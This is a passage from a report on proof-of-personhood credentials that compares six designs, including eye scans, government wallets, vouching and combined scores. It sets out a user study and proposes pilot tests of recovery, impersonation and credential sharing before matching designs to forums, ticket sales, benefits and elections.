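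Some people, such as night workers, carers, patients and prisoners, can't attend at any fixed hour, and organisers should estimate how many there are before a scheme starts. Attendance figures for pseudonym parties and Encointer's meetings are hard to find. The ledger records attendance for Idena, but Idena's members were earning money, and by the end operators ran most of the accounts. Ide and Sharma also found Idena's puzzle test hard for beginners, who have to pick out a meaningful story within the time allowed.

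Organisers of a party that records no names can refuse someone at the door, but nobody can easily cancel one person's membership. In Idena, an operator who held a member's key could end the membership by withdrawing the locked coins.

### Combined scores

Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, adds up several weak signs that an account belongs to a real person. According to *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026), these include activity on ordinary websites and on blockchains, biometrics, and vouching by others. A service can set a minimum score $T$ and admit anyone with

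$$\sum_i w_i x_i \ge T,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the user has shown proof number $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that proof.

With a score, someone who has five proofs and needs three can lose a phone number and an email account and still pass. People with short online histories have more trouble passing. If each of five equally weighted proofs is available to 70% of honest users, independently of the others, about 84% of them will have three or more, and the other 16% will fail. An attacker can pass by getting only the three cheapest proofs.

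*Identity Amortization* (2026) examines the cost of one more fake identity when an attacker can reuse resources across identities. If the software and servers cost $500 and the accounts for each fake cost $3, the first fake costs $503, but a thousand fakes cost an average of $3.50 each. A score based on the cost of the first would badly overstate the protection. The guarantee of uniqueness is even weaker, since an honest person with three email addresses and two phone numbers may be able to put together a second passing score.

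Whoever sets the weights can exclude thousands of people by raising the threshold, perhaps without knowing who those people are. Each company behind a proof can also close the account that the proof depends on.

### What 23 people wanted

Ide and Sharma also ran the main user study of personhood credentials. In October 2024 they interviewed 23 people online for 90 minutes each. They recruited the participants through social media and two crowdsourcing sites and paid them $30 each. Participants described how they proved their identity online, watched a short video about personhood credentials, and then discussed six uses: banking, health care, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks. Finally, they sketched their own designs and answered a survey.

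Governments were the most trusted issuers for all six uses, followed by non-profit organisations. Participants preferred a government document as the starting proof for everything except social media and chatbots. For a chatbot, most would rather give a phone number. One participant distrusted government credentials for social media, seeing them as another layer of surveillance. Another would stay with email and traditional checks because she knew what data the companies kept.

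Some people wanted to enrol at an office, as they had when opening a bank account, while others found that impractical. One warned that people who ask friends or family to set up a credential may end up sharing it, and suggested blocking use from unfamiliar places. This would stop some people who buy credentials, but it would also block honest travellers with new phones.

The sample differs greatly from the general public. Of the 23 participants, 87% had a degree, 65% had a background in technology, and nobody was over 54. The share who knew the main purpose of the credentials rose from 85% to 100% after the video, but this measures only what people remember for a few minutes. Participants were imagining the credentials, and nobody lost a phone, recovered an account or received an offer for a credential. The study therefore helps a designer choose an issuer that people will accept, but not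 predict how many will be locked out.

### Six designs and seven jobs

In the table, M marks a published measurement, I an inference from the design or from similar systems, and U something unknown.

| The user's job | Eye scan and key | Government wallet | Body check, no key | Vouching | Live events | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a credential | M: 17.9 million sign-ups | U: few wallets exist | M: 1.34 billion holders | M: 17,000 members in 2022 | I: fixed hours exclude some | I: hard without online accounts |
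| Check whose it is | I: iris match at an Orb | I: national ID card | I: enrolment agents check | I: skilled impostors pass | I: reliable if in person | I: weak |
| Keep it usable | I: phones get lost | I: phones get lost | M: 6.5% of checks fail | I: phones get lost | I: must keep attending | I: can lose some proofs |
| Recover it | U: no published success rate | I: new phone and ID card | I: find the number again | I: needs contacts chosen earlier | I: wait for the next event | I: reconnect accounts |
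| Replace it without counting twice | I: account stays the same | I: state record stays | I: number stays the same | I: new account may count again | I: everyone starts afresh | I: weak |
| Refuse to hand it over | U: accounts on sale, share unknown | U | I: a finger is hard to lend | U | M: 61% of Idena in large pools | I: accounts are cheap |
| Let an AI agent act | I: agent gets its own key | U | I: holder must be there | U | U | U |

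Five of the table's 42 entries are measurements, and three of those only count people who enrolled. None of the five is for recovery.

### Testing a scheme first

A buyer can fill some of these gaps with a pilot. The most important part is a recovery drill after a long delay, because people can easily restore an account they set up ten minutes earlier. The pilot should enrol 300 people who resemble the eventual users, including old people, people with cheap phones and people who rarely go online. Six months later, without warning, the organisers would give each participant a blank phone, have them seal their own phone in a bag, and give them a week to prove that they are a person. The project should offer no help beyond its normal support desk. The organisers would record who succeeds, how long it takes, and whether the old phone still works as a credential afterwards.

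Dropouts can hide failures in a pilot. If 240 of 300 participants come back and 12 of them fail, the failure rate looks like 5%. But the missing 60 may include people who lost the app and were embarrassed about it. If all 60 failed, the rate would be 72 in 300, or 24%. The pilot report should give both rates.

Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures among 300 people is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

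$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

In a scheme of 18 million people, 1% is 180,000. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, the pilot would need about 3,000 people without a single failure. Results for small groups are less certain. If 30 of the pilot's 300 users are over 75 and none of them fails, the true rate in that group could still be 9.5%. Comparing two designs also takes more people than most pilots have. Organisers need about 750 users for each design to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% failure rate from a 6% one.

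An impostor test runs on the same recovery system. With the owners' consent, strangers, friends and spouses each try to recover somebody else's account, and support staff handle these attempts alongside genuine ones without knowing which is which. The organisers publish the success rates of owners and impostors together, since a desk that refused everyone would stop every impostor. In Schechter and colleagues' study, trustees mostly resisted emails but often gave in to phone calls from people close to the owner, so a test that uses only email from strangers would miss the main danger. Testers should also have the cloned voices and forged documents that criminals use.

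A sharing test measures what people do when somebody wants to borrow or buy their credential. The organisers could offer randomly chosen participants $2, $10 or $50 for it, and send others a message from a fake support desk. They would reveal the test at once and cancel any credential that was handed over. They could then use the acceptance rate at each price to estimate the cost of buying 2,000 votes. Some participants will guess that the offer is a test, so the results probably understate how many would sell to a real buyer. The organisers should also ask a few families to help an elderly relative for a month, then check who holds the relative's phone and PIN.

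After launch, the operator should publish its failures every month. The number of failed checks is not enough on its own, as Aadhaar shows. The report should also give the number of people who failed every attempt, broken down by age, type of work and type of phone. It should count refused recoveries, accounts given to the wrong person, and people cut off, with the reason and the time it took to restore them. A scheme that cannot identify its users can still collect most of this at its own desks.

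### Matching a design to a use

A forum mostly wants to deter spam and make bans last. A wrongly excluded member loses little if the proof is optional and only earns a badge or the right to post more often. Accepting several kinds of proof, including a combined score, works well for a forum. A banned troll may return once with each kind of proof, but a forum can usually tolerate that. It should avoid schemes in which everyone starts afresh at each event, because a ban would last only until the next event. In the EU, a forum cannot lawfully make the state wallet the only way in.

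A ticket sale needs to count each buyer only once, for a few hours. World ID suits this because it gives each person one code per sale, and tokens from an intermediary that checks government wallets would also work. Recovery may take days, which is too slow for someone whose phone breaks on the morning of the sale. The seller should hold back some tickets, perhaps 2%, for people who bring an ID document to the box office. Touts will rent credentials whichever design the seller picks, so a popular concert also needs a rule that limits resale, such as checking at the door that the buyer is present.

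For a public benefit, the worst outcome is turning away a hungry family. The state already knows whom it owes money, so it can use its own records and a national ID card, and should not depend on a private scheme that might change its rules or close. A fingerprint or face check helps people who have no phone, provided that staff can override it on the spot and somebody counts the overrides. If officials judge refusing a real claimant to be ten times as bad as paying a false one, then a check that shuts out 1.8% of claimants, as in the ration shop example, has to stop false claims worth more than 18% of the total to do more good than harm.

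An election has to resist vote selling and coercion, and the losing side will look for errors. For a binding public election, a polling station with an electoral roll, a private booth and a clerk who can deal with a lost card works better than any of the six designs, which mostly leave voters to use a phone without help, possibly in front of a coercer. An online community voting on its own affairs can use World ID's permanent accounts or hold a live event just before the vote. It should publish how many members missed the vote because they were waiting for replacement credentials, and repeat the vote if that number is larger than the winning margin.
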